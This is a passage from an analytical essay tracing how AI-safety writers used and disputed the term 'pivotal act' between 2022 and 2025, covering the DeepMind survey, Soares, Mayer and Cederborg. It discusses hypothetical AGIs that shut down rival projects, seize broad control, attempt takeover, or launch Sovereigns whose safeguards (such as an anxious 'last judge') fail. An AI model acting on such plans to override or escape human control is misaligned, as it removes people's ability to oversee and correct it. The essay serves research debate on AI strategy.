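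The result is less clear for Arnold and the people he was correcting. "We should delay AGI by ten years" doesn't contradict anything in his post. If they meant only that a delay would help, he was objecting only to their choice of words. But if they thought a delay would be enough, as their surprise suggested, their strategy was also mistaken.

### Can anyone stop a term from changing?

Some commenters asked whether a guarded term could work at all. One called the effort "doomed", because jargon always changes and people always use the same words differently in different contexts. The commenter advised writers to use more words when the meaning matters, for instance by saying at the start that they mean the technical definition. They admitted to not having paid much attention to Arnold's post, but the advice is still good, because it takes little effort and doesn't require anyone else to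 cooperate. However, writers forget to keep doing this. In April, for example, Critch said which kind of pivotal act he was criticising, then dropped the qualification in his summary and conclusion.

In another post, *Avoiding Jargon Confusion*, Arnold wrote that some people try to prevent misuse of jargon by punishing it, and that he didn't think they could win. He recommended that anyone who coins a specialised term also name the more common ideas near it, so that people don't use the specialised term for those. Someone replied that the fight might be winnable in some contexts, and that if people who cared about clear language couldn't agree to use words precisely, it was worth asking how they had failed so badly.

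One of Arnold's examples was "affordance", a word for an action that an object makes possible. *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988) popularised the word among designers. Touchscreen designers needed a word for the visible marks that show people where to touch, and started calling those affordances. The book's author, Donald Norman, objected at first. In the 2013 edition he offered them "signifier" instead.

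Nobody had properly named the ideas related to "pivotal act". When Bensinger edited the Arbital page in 2021, he included names for catastrophes and for the larger group that contains both good and bad events, but not for useful things that fall short of being pivotal. Arnold's 2022 post didn't name those either. The missing name only partly explains the misuse, because people could already say "a long delay", which just sounds less important. Arnold admitted that exaggeration was among the hardest causes of misuse to fight, and a new name for delays would work only if people found it nearly as impressive as "pivotal act".

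A commenter on *Avoiding Jargon Confusion* argued that changes in meaning can be improvements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "infohazard" to cover any true information that could cause harm, including information that is dangerous only in the wrong hands. Many people now use it only for information that harms whoever knows it or makes them harm others. The commenter thought the newer meaning was more useful and that insisting on Bostrom's definition usually caused confusion.

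By that standard, the 2021 change to "pivotal act" was good, since people often needed a word for good acts and rarely needed one for both good and bad acts. The delay sense is harder to defend because it groups a six-year halt that saves humanity with one that leaves the danger unchanged, when that is the difference people most need to see.

Another commenter on the same post suggested that a term's meaning can be distorted when people choose its main example for being controversial. "Nudge" is a broad term for ways of influencing choices, such as putting fruit at eye level in a shop. But the best-known example is making people organ donors unless they opt out, and the commenter remembered Cass Sunstein, who promoted nudges, being annoyed by this. The commenter wasn't certain of the history and asked others to check it. If the account is right, "burn all GPUs" has had a similar effect on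 "pivotal act", except that Yudkowsky picked the controversial example himself.

There was also a case for letting the strict and loose meanings coexist. "Schelling point" originally meant a place where people would meet without having communicated, and some people now use it for any agreed meeting place. One commenter asked who cared, since experts could keep using the strict meaning among themselves. The reply was that listeners can't tell which meaning a speaker intends when both would make sense. This is especially a problem for "pivotal act", because a permanent shutdown of rival labs could fit almost every meaning of the term.

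### A less tempting name

Another way to protect a definition is to choose a name that people won't want to misuse. A commenter on Arnold's 2022 post said that "pivotal act" sounded like something a journalist or a literature professor might make up, and was "screaming out" for people to use it hyperbolically. The commenter recommended starting with an obvious placeholder such as "foo", agreeing on a definition, and only then making a name from words in the definition. Writers could also copy a standard footnote with a short definition and a link to the full one.

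Because the Arbital definition refers to a large positive difference a billion years later, the commenter came up with the term "gigayear benefit". Frequent use might shorten it to "gigyben", which the commenter thought sounded like a children's superhero. The commenter thought it was too late to rename pivotal acts and wanted people to do better with future terms.

Arnold basically agreed. He thought that whoever invents jargon is responsible for making it hard to distort, and that a very specific idea should have a name that sounds very specific. People would still misuse such names to seem clever, but they would have less of an excuse. He liked "gigayear impact", though he still found the concept of a guarded term helpful.

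Neither name would have solved the problem. "Gigayear benefit" leaves out the requirement that the act drastically improve humanity's odds. Raising those odds from 50 to 51 percent has an enormous expected benefit a billion years from now, but Yudkowsky says it isn't pivotal. Someone seeking a grant could truthfully claim a gigayear benefit for a project with a tiny contribution. "Gigayear impact" has the same fault, and it would also seem to include disasters, bringing back the ambiguity that Bensinger had removed the year before.

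Another suggestion was to use acronyms, because readers would know they had to look them up. "CIA" meant nothing to people before they heard of the Central Intelligence Agency, but they already had their own ideas about the words "pivotal" and "act". Arnold disagreed because acronyms soon become cluttered and hard to tell apart, a problem he already had with the names of organisations.

One commenter on *Avoiding Jargon Confusion* made a similar complaint about "System 1" and "System 2", names for fast and slow thinking, saying it was very difficult to remember which was which. However, they preferred such names to ones that suggest a wrong meaning. An acronym might therefore have protected Yudkowsky's definition, but fewer people might have remembered or discussed it.

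### Who decides what the term means?

One objection came from a reader who followed Arnold's advice and opened the Arbital page, but soon stopped reading. This reader liked the concept and generally favoured using phrases as people had defined them. But the page describes stretching a guarded term as an unusually strong discourtesy, and the reader had never heard of guarded terms. The reader objected that one author can't make something rude by announcing that it is, without wider agreement first.

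The reader was also annoyed by so many similar terms at once. The opening gives two synonyms for "pivotal act", then a contrasting term and a broader one, each with an abbreviation, and then two terms that people should no longer use. The list made it harder to remember the term that mattered, and it suggested a long history of use that the reader didn't think existed.

The page also describes how "AI alignment researchers" use the term and why their usage had changed by late 2021. The reader was about 95 percent sure that these researchers were roughly half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. The reader called the description "frame control", roughly, getting people to accept a way of seeing things by presenting it as already settled. The reader didn't think anyone had done this on purpose, but decided to keep using "pivotal act" the way they heard other people use it.

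Someone asked how a field could have precise technical terms if the surrounding politics kept wearing down their meanings. Another suggestion was to reword the page so that the author asked readers not to use the term that way, and to pass on the request, instead of declaring the use discourteous. That would keep most of the benefit of guarding a term without claiming an authority the author doesn't have.

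Arnold agreed that the page contained some frame control but thought the reader had given up too easily. The term "pivotal act" exists only because Yudkowsky thought the concept was important, and people were discussing it publicly because he had started talking about it, so refusing to find out what he meant seemed very strange to Arnold. Arnold also said that Arbital had always been a sort of unfinished test site, where he thought Yudkowsky had been more or less privately writing a textbook for the community he wanted to build. He thought it was unfair to judge the page as if Yudkowsky had prepared it for LessWrong, since Arnold himself had brought it there.

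This is a good reason to read the page, but not to adopt its definition. To understand Yudkowsky, people need to know how he uses the term, but they can use it differently in their own writing if they say so.

Arnold's defence also doesn't cover everything the reader disliked. He said a norm of admitting to frame control certainly hadn't existed when Yudkowsky wrote the page in 2015. But the passage about researchers' usage in late 2021 came from Bensinger's edit, only seven months before this argument. The reader's guess of half a dozen may have been too low, but the page contained no evidence for a larger number.

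The Arbital page also didn't fully explain what Yudkowsky meant by "pivotal act". In *AGI Ruin* he had just used the term in the narrower prevention sense. Someone who had read only the page would have thought that uploading fifty researchers qualified, and might have been puzzled when he rejected proposals because they wouldn't stop other labs.

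## August 2022 to 2023: agreement depends on the definition

Two months after Arnold asked people to stop stretching the term, eight researchers at DeepMind rated the arguments in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. Some of them had to explain what they meant by "pivotal act" before they could say whether they agreed with his points about it. Victoria Krakovna, who works on AGI safety at DeepMind, published the results on 12 August 2022 as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*.

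### The DeepMind survey

The eight belonged to DeepMind's alignment team but did not speak for the whole team or the company. Krakovna published their answers without names and sorted each row of ratings from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't trace one person's ratings across points. All eight had previously read *AGI Ruin*, but some looked only at one- or two-sentence summaries when rating. Each person gave each point a single score. According to Krakovna's post, two would have been better, one for whether a statement was true and one for how much it mattered to the risk, because people who accepted a statement but not its supposed consequences often ended up near the middle of the scale.

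Three of the points are directly about pivotal acts. The team's summary puts point 6, that a pivotal act is necessary, among those that drew the most disagreement, and points 7 and 9 among the most controversial. Respondents who explained their answers in a comment gave these ratings:

| Point in *AGI Ruin* | Agree | Mostly agree | Unclear | Mostly disagree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6. A pivotal act is necessary | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
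| 7. There are no weak pivotal acts | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9. An AI able to perform one could also kill everybody | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These are counts of comments, four or five for each point, and not the votes of all eight people.

Under point 6, one respondent rejected the claim if "pivotal act" means a "discrete, powerful, gameboard-flipping action", but apparently not if it means anything that would end the acute risk period. The same phrase appears under points 7 and 9, where the respondent, probably the same person, agreed. On this narrower definition, the world doesn't need a pivotal act, but anyone who wanted one would need a powerful and dangerous AI. Agreeing with point 7 therefore concedes very little, because the definition already excludes weak acts.

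Another respondent agreed with point 7 if the aim is to prevent any other AGI from being created, which is much harder than preventing only unaligned ones. A respondent who mostly agreed with point 6 complained that "act" sounds like a single fast move, when a strategy that people could understand and carry out at their own speed would probably be enough. Another called point 6 unclear because humans might end the acute risk period without an AGI.

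The team's summary similarly reports that the respondents thought it necessary to end the acute risk period, but rejected the assumption that a few people would end it through one discrete, unilateral action. Some of them were rating a summary of point 6 that describes only a large task that stops other people from building an AGI that destroys the world, without that assumption. They may have got it from the rest of *AGI Ruin*, where one of the first groups to have AGI must "flip the gameboard", or from Critch, who in June had restricted pivotal acts to a single agent.

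If Krakovna had instead asked whether somebody must end the acute risk period, point 6 would probably not have been among the most disputed. But responses from eight people on one team can't show how common each meaning was in the field. They can't show this even for those eight, because most of the comments on these points don't define the term.

### What remained in dispute

A better definition would not have produced full agreement. The respondents were more hopeful than Yudkowsky about cooperation. None of those who commented on his claim that the world can't just decide not to build AGI agreed with it outright; three called it unclear and one mostly disagreed. One of the three thought Western AI labs could feasibly cooperate and that this might be enough to end the acute risk period, or at least buy time.

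The strongest objection to point 6 was that it gets the politics backwards. This respondent expected a tiny group to want to build an extremely ambitious AGI, and most of the world to prefer more limited systems that could still create a lot of wealth. The respondent saw no need for a tiny group to save everyone else, and thought an AGI would be more useful for getting people to adopt stronger restrictions, explaining the risks of misalignment, improving regulation, or advancing alignment faster than other AI research.

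A commenter asked how any of this would keep people alive. The commenter argued that explaining the risks helps only if it eventually stops every PC owner from destroying the world, and that an aligned superhuman AI has to go to somebody, and asked whether the plan was to give one to every factory owner. The question was fair, because the respondent didn't say how these measures would end the danger. But if better regulation did end it, that would be a pivotal act in the prevention sense, so the respondent was proposing candidates for a pivotal act while rejecting the term.

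When asked, Krakovna said the team's disagreement was mainly about facts rather than values. Most of the team thought it unlikely that humanity would need "a discrete action by a small group of people that flips the gameboard". They also disliked the framing, for reasons similar to Critch's.

Krakovna's own definition was broader. In a January 2023 interview, *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, The Sharp Left Turn and Paradigms of AI Alignment*, she described a pivotal act as an intervention that prevents anyone in the world from launching an unaligned AGI. She added that MIRI generally believed this was possible only by deploying one's own AGI, which seemed very risky to her. She objected to the whole framing because it assumes that nothing else would work, and contrasted it with cooperation between companies and steady alignment research. By her definition, however, cooperation that reliably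 prevented anyone from launching an unaligned AGI would itself be a pivotal act, so her objection was really to the belief she attributed to MIRI.

One reader of the survey used "pivotal act" in another sense, to mean an extraordinary effort, such as taking high-risk, high-reward bets or sacrificing a twenty-year plan for a five-year one. The reader inferred that anyone who saw no need for a pivotal act must think existing resources were sufficient, expect AGI much later than Yudkowsky did, or expect the world's priorities to change. This puzzled a member of the DeepMind team, since people would have to carry out a pivotal act with existing resources too. After the reader apologised for misusing the term and explained what they had meant, the team member replied that the team thought it should stay on its current course.

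Krakovna later wrote that she had not repeated the survey but expected the overall pattern to hold, perhaps with slightly more disagreement. Progress on AI governance had made her somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation. She had hoped that other organisations would run the survey too, but apparently none did.

### Soares on safe AI

In two posts that October, MIRI's Nate Soares used "pivotal act" to mean something that ends the acute risk period. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (Soares, 2022), published on 7 October, he objected to people calling him an "AI safety" researcher because he thought the label encouraged them to believe that a safe but useless AGI would be a success, or that safety means never taking a risk.

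He adopted Yudkowsky's low bar for safety, no more than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people. He added that the AI must be useful for pivotal acts, because people can already build systems that won't destroy the world. The hard part is building one that is "safe and relevant". He thought a team that got the risk below 50 percent for an AGI able to end the acute risk period would have solved most of alignment and could easily reduce the risk much further.

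Soares compared this with a circuit that gives the right answer 51 percent of the time. Engineers can make such a circuit reliable by running it repeatedly and taking the majority answer. With 10,000 runs, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, but only if the errors are independent. Nor can anyone deploy an AGI 10,000 times to find out whether it usually kills people.

A commenter asked whether, if two parallel universes each deployed such an AGI with small random differences, the chance of disaster in both would be only 25 percent. It would be if each AGI's behaviour were like a separate coin toss. But if the 50 percent reflects doubt about whether the team's method works at all, both universes survive or neither does, and the chance of two disasters is 50 percent. In that case, the team can reduce the risk only by finding out whether its method works. Soares may still be right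 that this is easier than getting to 50 percent, but the circuit doesn't show it.

He uses "pivotal" more narrowly than Arbital does, since an AI that only built the scanner in Arbital's example of uploading researchers might not be relevant by his standard.

### A critic who partly changed sides

The first commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum cited Critch and rejected the plan to build an AI whose pivotal act ensures that nobody ever builds a misaligned AGI. The commenter saw safety as an ongoing process with several layers, including monitoring and careful deployment.

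This was a fair description of what Soares wanted the AI for. Bensinger answered that a successful pivotal act would need all those layers too. He agreed that safety had to be ongoing, since an act that only delays disaster fails. But he expected the process to begin with something fast and discrete. He asked what the critic would do instead, given that anyone with a home computer would eventually be able to train an AGI that could destroy the world.

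The critic expected governments and large companies to stay well ahead of individuals and to be able to contain a dangerous AGI after somebody built it, by denying it resources and exposing its plans. The critic also had more faith in governments, pointing out that only eight countries had nuclear weapons (the usual count is nine) and that the United States had just restricted sales of advanced chips to China. These are reasons to think that defence might be manageable, which Byrnes had been very pessimistic about.

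But the critic also said that the pivotal act Bensinger had suggested to Critch, which involved running human minds on computers, seemed much more reasonable than "burn all GPUs". They disliked the term because they pictured one dramatic action that guarantees safety forever, perhaps by coercion, and they might be more open to alternatives. They still doubted this example, because copying a mind probably requires experiments on human brains that an early AGI could not skip. They would also be much more open to dramatic acts if a single lab turned out to be close to an AGI that could destroy the world.

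A different example removed part of the critic's objection without changing the forecasts. This is only one person's response, but the change is easier to interpret than the DeepMind ratings because the critic explained it.

### Who gets to decide the future

In his other post, *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (8 October 2022), Soares responded to people who asked whether a small part of humanity should have so much control over everyone's fate. He said that a competent worldwide collaboration would be ideal, but since none existed, the job of preventing the catastrophe would fall to whoever happened to be in a position to do it.

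He agreed with the critics that it would be wrong for a small group to decide how the future goes. He thought it would be terrible for any modern society to fix its morals in place forever, just as it would have been for the ancient Romans. In his view, the group should therefore make the world safe from AGI, then hand the larger questions to a process that allows moral progress. It should make no lasting decisions about the future until the acute risk period and its time pressure are over.

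His critics had conflated control over who may build AGI with control over what humanity eventually becomes. Bensinger made the same distinction using the analogy of a fire brigade, which puts out a fire without asking residents to vote but doesn't go on to govern the town. By putting out the fire, he meant preventing everyone's death in the near future, not ending hunger or curing cancer.

However, a fire brigade answers to a government that can dismiss it, while a group able to stop every dangerous AI project on Earth might answer to nobody and would decide for itself when the emergency was over. Soares replied, in part, that all the serious alignment researchers he knew of were trying to avoid imposing their own values, and that he expected the ability to save the world to go with a willingness to give up power afterwards. He gave no evidence for that correlation, and the people in charge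 of an AGI might be executives or officials rather than the researchers he knew.

He also wrote that if people do the job properly, "it shouldn't matter who does the job". A critic called this literally false. Someone replied on the Alignment Forum, referring the critic to Arbital's page on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. They added that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky was claiming that everyone would end up agreeing about vanilla and chocolate.

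One commenter who strongly endorsed the post still saw a drawback to leaving the future open, because people free to choose their future could choose one that contains torture. The commenter dreaded being offered a button that would end all suffering but also make their own ideas about a good life permanent. Soares's distinction doesn't settle that case, because refusing to press the button is also a decision with lasting effects.

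### Mayer's act with nobody in charge

In *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are*, published on 5 November 2023, Johannes Mayer found that many readers still equated a pivotal act with using AGI to take over the world. He recommended the Arbital page and set out to summarise it, but his definition is stricter. He says a pivotal act takes humanity out of danger and into a position from which it can flourish. Most importantly, it must prevent anyone from building a misaligned AGI, which Arbital does not require.

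Mayer partly agreed with the readers he was correcting. He thought that preventing every misaligned AGI takes a great deal of control over the world, and that in this sense somebody had to take it over "at least to a certain extent". He complained that people who preferred regulation often overlooked how much control a successful regulator would need. But he denied that someone must take control before an act counts as pivotal. If a person could run a copy of their own mind a million times faster than normal, the copy would do more than 2,700 years of thinking in a day. It could then gain enough control to stop dangerous projects, or simply solve alignment. Creating the copy would already be pivotal because safety would very probably follow.

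His counterexample to the takeover reading was a hypothetical article that explained alignment so clearly, and was so tempting to share, that everyone who read it became practically incapable of building a misaligned AGI by accident. Its writer would need only an internet connection. No government or AI would be in charge afterwards, and any control that existed would be spread across the readers' brains.

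One commenter was still unsure how a pivotal act differed from seizing the world and using that power only to protect it. The commenter said that if the article counted as a pivotal act even with nobody in control, it corrected a real misunderstanding. Mayer confirmed that it did count, provided that its contents reached everyone who might build such an AGI, now or later, and that none of them wanted to build one. Those conditions are so strong that the article is nearly useless as a plan, though it helps test the definition. Mayer also admitted that before writing the post he had implicitly assumed that a pivotal act must put someone in a position of power, though he used the term often and had read the original page.

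Like the DeepMind respondents, another commenter objected that the term implies a single action, when many people and AIs might reduce the risk in small steps. Mayer replied that any series of actions can itself be called an action, and that even "upload a human" is shorthand for a long project. He cared about whether the whole plan would save humanity with very high probability.

This answers the complaint, but it makes the term much less informative. If a pivotal act can consist of any number of steps by any number of people, Critch's pivotal process is one too, provided it works. Yudkowsky's claim that humanity needs a pivotal act then means little more than that something has to make humanity safe, and the DeepMind respondents had already agreed to that. His claim becomes controversial again when he adds that one of the first groups to have AGI must perform the act.

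Mayer's standard could still exclude many acts, because he judged an act by what would actually follow from it. A commenter suggested that an AI might try to take over the world, kill thousands or millions of people and narrowly fail, and that frightened governments would then ban further development. The commenter stressed that nobody should try this. Mayer agreed that a lasting ban would be pivotal, but he put the chance of getting one this way below 50 percent and probably below 10 percent. He thought governments that had just watched an AI almost succeed were likely to start building their own.

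## 2024 and 2025: must a pivotal act buy time?

Much of the appeal of a pivotal act is that a group that no longer had to fear its rivals could, in theory, take as long as it liked over its next decision. Cederborg (2024), in *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time*, argued that such a group might still have to hurry, because its members could start competing with one another. He had made the point briefly in an earlier post with Chi Nguyen. The longer version appeared on LessWrong on 3 October 2024, according to the site's index, *Pivotal Acts*. By mid-December it had seven comments, all at least partly about whether he had used the term "pivotal act" correctly.

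### Haste after the rivals are gone

Cederborg calls this haste internal time pressure. Let *E* be the number of years until some rival builds an AI that kills everyone, and *I* the number of years until a faction inside the leading group acts early for reasons of its own. Then

time available = min(*E*, *I*).

If *E* is two years and *I* is five, stopping every rival gives a group five years instead of two. That still isn't enough if the group needs ten years to make its next decision safely.

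Cederborg makes the group's situation as favourable as he can to show how a faction could come to be in a hurry. Its members have made themselves more intelligent and keep improving the method they used. As a precaution, they try each new version on only a quarter of the group. They build a limited AI that uploads them and gives them unlimited time to work, so that rival projects no longer threaten them. It also keeps everyone calm and sane, and guarantees that any later AI will have exactly the goals its builders intend. A majority of the group can launch a Sovereign, an AI that makes its own long-term plans. A majority can also take away a member's vote, in case the method has gone wrong.

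The members already have a popular proposal for the Sovereign's goals, and nobody has found a serious problem with it. They plan to study it for a very long time before deciding. Then members of the newest generation notice that the latest version of the method has changed their values. In Cederborg's example, they have come to hate fragile technical plans for their own sake, even when failure would do no harm and trial and error would be fun.

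If the others find out, they can vote to disenfranchise the newest generation. If they don't, the next round of enhancement will probably produce people with different values again. Either way, the newest generation will lose its say over how the Sovereign works, including the rules for any off switch, unless it gets the Sovereign launched soon.

Some invented numbers show why it might take the risk. Suppose the faction values a sound future that it helped to shape at 1, a sound future shaped entirely by others at 0.6, and a future ruined by a hidden flaw at 0. It puts the chance of a hidden flaw at 10 percent, and the chance of losing control if it waits at 50 percent. If waiting would bring any flaw to light, then

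launch now: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

wait: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

The faction does better by launching, but everyone else takes on a 10 percent risk of disaster for no benefit. The result depends heavily on how bad a flaw could be. If the faction thought a flawed Sovereign might be worth −10, launching would be worth −0.1 and it would wait. Cederborg similarly allows that the faction might confess and hope for the best, or accept losing control if someone found a serious enough flaw in time.

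The faction would also need votes. If it makes up a quarter of the group and votes together, it must win over slightly more than a third of the others. Cederborg expects it to be good at this, since any method that selects people with important new ideas will probably also select people who can persuade others of them. The faction could even use true arguments, such as warning that a future generation might have alien values and hide them, as the faction itself does.

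Uploading protects the group from outsiders, who think thousands of times more slowly, but it doesn't help with this because the members all run at the same speed.

The problem can also arise without enhanced humans or secrets. In Cederborg's other example, ordinary people control the limited AI, which will launch a Sovereign only if two-thirds vote for it in a referendum. A large majority favours one set of goals, but a minority with different values grows every year. If the majority starts with 70 percent of the vote and loses one point a year, it can still win after three years but not after four. Its members may therefore decide to launch before they have finished checking.

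This is a problem for Nate Soares's advice to make no lasting decisions until the acute risk period and its time pressure are over. Cederborg's examples suggest that the time pressure could continue after the danger from rival projects ends. A builder could reply that the voting rules are at fault, and that a limited AI could refuse to launch any Sovereign for the first thousand years. That would remove the reason to hurry, provided nobody could change the rule. But somebody has to choose the rule before the limited AI starts work, possibly while rivals are still close behind.

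### Deciding what a later AI should want

Internal time pressure would matter less if the group could quickly recognise a bad goal, but Cederborg doubts that it could. He distinguishes hitting an alignment target (building an AI that has the goals its builders chose) from analysing the target (finding out what would happen if they succeeded). He compares this to the difference between putting a man on the Moon and predicting how the Moon programme will affect society.

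People who excel at the engineering might be poor at the analysis. An engineer typically builds towards a known result by adding parts he already understands. Someone looking for hidden assumptions may do better by sketching many complete proposals and trying to break them. If these habits conflict, a method that selects for successful AI builders could select against good critics. Even if it didn't, the best critic in a small enhanced group might be worse than the best among billions of ordinary people, or might do poor work under pressure.

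Cederborg's main evidence that flaws can stay hidden comes from coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to base an AI's goals on people's better-informed wishes. In the most recently published version, delegates for different people bargain in an imagined parliament. According to Cederborg, this gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and the more harm they want to do, the more influence they get. He thinks the result would be massively worse than extinction. This version was fairly prominent because it was the one on Arbital, but the flaw went unnoticed for years. Yudkowsky added a description of the flaw to the Arbital page in 2023.

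Cederborg also finds this case encouraging. Describing the flaw presumably removed most of the danger that somebody would build that AI, which made the world safer without anyone having to find a good target. He wants people to begin such work now, while no faction is in a hurry, and says that no research project is dedicated to it.

Cederborg admits that each detail he adds makes his story less likely, but he includes them because readers might otherwise think that nothing like it could happen. He argues that one plausible path to disaster refutes the claim that current knowledge is safe. But most people who call something safe mean that disaster is unlikely, and a single detailed story can't show how likely disaster is. A critic of his wider argument said that nobody should ever create a Sovereign. Cederborg answered that this was mostly irrelevant, because what matters is whether somebody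 eventually will.

### Wentworth's objection and Randall's answer

John Wentworth commented only on the title. He wrote that "something which does not buy ample time is not a pivotal act" and quoted the Arbital page's summary of the definition. He added that the page warns at length against watering the term down.

Neither the words Wentworth quoted nor the rest of the definition mentions time, so in trying to protect the definition he had added a requirement to it. He may have got the requirement from the examples MIRI's circle preferred. Yudkowsky had praised a ban on large computing systems that would last until somebody chose to lift it, and Bensinger liked acts that could last as long as necessary. Wentworth may also have thought that alignment is so hard that only a great deal of time could drastically improve humanity's odds. On that view, every real pivotal act does buy ample time,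 but the view is a forecast about alignment, and someone who disagrees with it hasn't misused the term.

Martin Randall, another LessWrong user, replied that something that *might* not buy ample time can still be pivotal. He quoted Arbital's example of the fifty uploaded researchers, who might still fail to solve alignment. He thought Cederborg's limited AI was equivalent to the one in that example, and that it would also drastically increase the probability of a win.

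Randall was right about the definition but chose an awkward example. *Pivotal act* contrasts the uploaded researchers with people who "don't have practically-unlimited time to check their work", so if the uploaded researchers fail, it won't be for lack of time. The example shows that an act can be pivotal without guaranteeing success, which Wentworth hadn't denied. Two other examples on the page would have answered him better: the card that raises the share of good superintelligences in the deck from 10 to 90 percent, and enhancing human intelligence, which might make researchers much better without slowing anyone down.

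Wentworth marked Randall's reply with LessWrong's "Agreed" reaction. After this, readers' votes raised the agreement score on Wentworth's original objection to plus seven. Cederborg found it odd that people kept endorsing a statement its author seemed to have given up, and asked whether anyone could explain it.

One explanation is that Wentworth hadn't given it up. His statement was about acts that *do not* buy ample time, and Randall's was about acts that *might not*. A person can consistently believe that an act must buy ample time to be pivotal and that nobody can be sure beforehand whether it will. Voters may also have read Wentworth's comment but not the reply. The total is weak evidence of how common his reading was, because LessWrong gives more weight to established users' votes and seven points could come from two or three people.

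The user faul_sname made the related point that people may not be able to know in advance whether an act would be pivotal. This is a bigger problem for Wentworth's version than for Arbital's. People can estimate beforehand how much an act would improve the odds, as Arbital's version requires, though they may estimate badly. To apply Wentworth's, they would have to wait and see whether the time it bought lasted.

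### The search for a new title

Cederborg agreed to change his title, although he still thought he had followed normal usage. He didn't want to interfere if Wentworth was trying to reserve the term for acts that are guaranteed to buy a lot of time. If nobody had a better idea, he would call the post "Internal Time Pressure", which was accurate but wouldn't tell new readers much. He also suggested "Shutting Down all Competing AI Projects is not Actually a Pivotal Act".

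Someone, probably Wentworth, since Cederborg had been asking him, called that an excellent title. Randall asked Cederborg to keep the original, which he thought was correct both by the definition and by the way people used the term. He thought the proposed replacement would be a mistake and would add to the confusion. He was right about the replacement, because some shutdowns are plainly pivotal by Arbital's definition.

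Cederborg finally chose a title that avoided the term. It begins "Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time" and gives internal time pressure as the reason. By then he accepted Randall's argument and said that Wentworth's statement was false. But he had found a different fault in the old title: it implied that launching the limited AI was a good thing, which he had meant to leave open. The limited AI saves everyone from rival projects, but it also lets somebody build a Sovereign with terrible goals.

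This exposes a gap in Arbital's definition, which treats making the long-run future much better as equivalent to making a win much more likely. The two usually go together, but if some outcomes are worse than extinction, a win can become more likely while the future gets worse on average. Suppose a win is worth 1, extinction 0, and a future of widespread torture −10. Before the limited AI, humanity has a 5 percent chance of a win and otherwise dies out, for an average of 0.05. Afterwards, the chances are 60 percent for a win, 30 percent for extinction and 10 percent for torture. A win is twelve times as likely, but the average has fallen to −0.4.

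The new title also doesn't quite fit the post. In Cederborg's scenario, the limited AI removes the threat posed by rival projects "without needing to interfere with those projects", so it doesn't shut them down.

### Was "shutdown" already the usual meaning?

Cederborg said in his defence that many people, including Wentworth, already used "pivotal act" as shorthand for removing the time pressure from competing AI projects. All his examples of this usage except the Arbital page came from one discussion, under Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* in April 2022.

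He began with Critch's sentence about a pivotal act "of the form" of a forcible shutdown, and said that nobody seemed to have challenged it. The sentence supports him less than he thought, because its wording describes one kind of pivotal act among several. His other example, Critch's looser opening summary, is better evidence.

Scott Alexander's comment, which equated the two abilities outright, is the clearest case. But he was answering a post about that kind of act, so he may just have been using the term as Critch had.

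Cederborg also linked to three of Wentworth's own comments. He thought that in one of them Wentworth used "pivotal act" interchangeably with shutting down all competing projects. He probably meant the comment where Wentworth replied that melting the world's GPUs would not be pivotal without some way to keep people from making new ones. If so, the comment fits what Wentworth said in 2024 better than the shutdown sense, because Wentworth was objecting that the shutdown wouldn't last.

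In another comment, by Cederborg's account, Wentworth accepted that uploading a design team would be pivotal but doubted the plan for other reasons. The comment Cederborg probably means says that by the time anyone could run human minds on computers, AI would already have overtaken them. Uploading doesn't shut anyone down, so Wentworth's acceptance counts against the shutdown sense, though it fits Cederborg's looser description of removing time pressure. The remaining comment equates successful regulation with a pivotal act, which fits the prevention sense rather than the shutdown sense.

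The weakest evidence is Yudkowsky's promise to change how he talked about pivotal acts if humanity ever developed the electromagnetic-pulse devices Critch wanted for disabling hardware. Cederborg inferred that Yudkowsky accepted stopping all competing projects as a pivotal act, but admitted that the case wasn't unequivocal. Yudkowsky didn't call the devices a pivotal act, and he may have meant that he would stop saying an AI lab has to perform one. Critch had also proposed the devices for emergencies, not for shutting down every competitor.

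Even if Yudkowsky did accept it, a lasting shutdown can be an example of a pivotal act without being what the term means. Cederborg's evidence shows that Critch and Alexander sometimes treated the two as the same in one conversation, but it doesn't show that this use was "very well established", as he called it. Johannes Mayer's 2023 complaint that many readers equated pivotal acts with using AGI to take over the world would have supported his case better.

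### Dave's AI

After changing the title, Cederborg described another scenario that he said the old title would have suited. A man called Dave launches an AI that permanently shuts down all competing projects. Without it, some other AI would almost certainly have killed everyone soon. Dave's AI also makes sure that any later AI has the goals its builders intend. Cederborg suggests that the United Nations Security Council might have authorised it, and that voters around the world will choose the goals of the Sovereign that comes next, so the scenario doesn't require Dave to be a tyrant.

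Internal time pressure then forces people to launch the Sovereign very quickly. Cederborg doesn't say what causes the pressure this time, but a shrinking majority like the one in his referendum would be enough to cause it. In this scenario, researchers have already made great progress on alignment targets, and all but one of the many proposals would lead to a clear win.

The exception, which he calls VarAI, represents each person's wishes as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is for that person. VarAI rescales the numbers so that everyone's have the same variance, adds them up for each outcome, and picks the outcome with the highest total. The rescaling is meant to keep anyone from gaining influence by using bigger numbers.

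Cederborg says this method has a flaw that is obvious once explained, but he doesn't explain it. A simple case shows that equal variance doesn't mean equal influence. Suppose Ann ranks a hundred possible outcomes evenly from worst to best, while Bob wants one particular outcome and doesn't care about the other ninety-nine. After rescaling, the gap between Ann's best and worst outcomes is about 3.4, and the gap between Bob's favourite and everything else is about 10, so it takes three people like Ann to outvote Bob on the one outcome he cares about.

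In Cederborg's story, VarAI would build a successor that gently reduces both suffering and the number of people. Most people would live very pleasantly for centuries, but after some conversations with the AI, few would choose to live for millennia. If someone asked to be left alone, the AI would wait a couple of centuries and then politely ask whether they wanted to talk. Humanity would die out over a few dozen generations, and by then nobody would mind.

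Two possible safeguards fail. Dave has designed his AI not to discuss alignment targets because he fears it might interfere by accident, so it can't warn anyone. People also add a "last judge", a simulated mind that can look at the planned future and veto it, but it turns out to be very anxious and reluctant to object to anything, especially a future in which almost everyone is happy. If nobody spots the flaw before the vote, VarAI might win.

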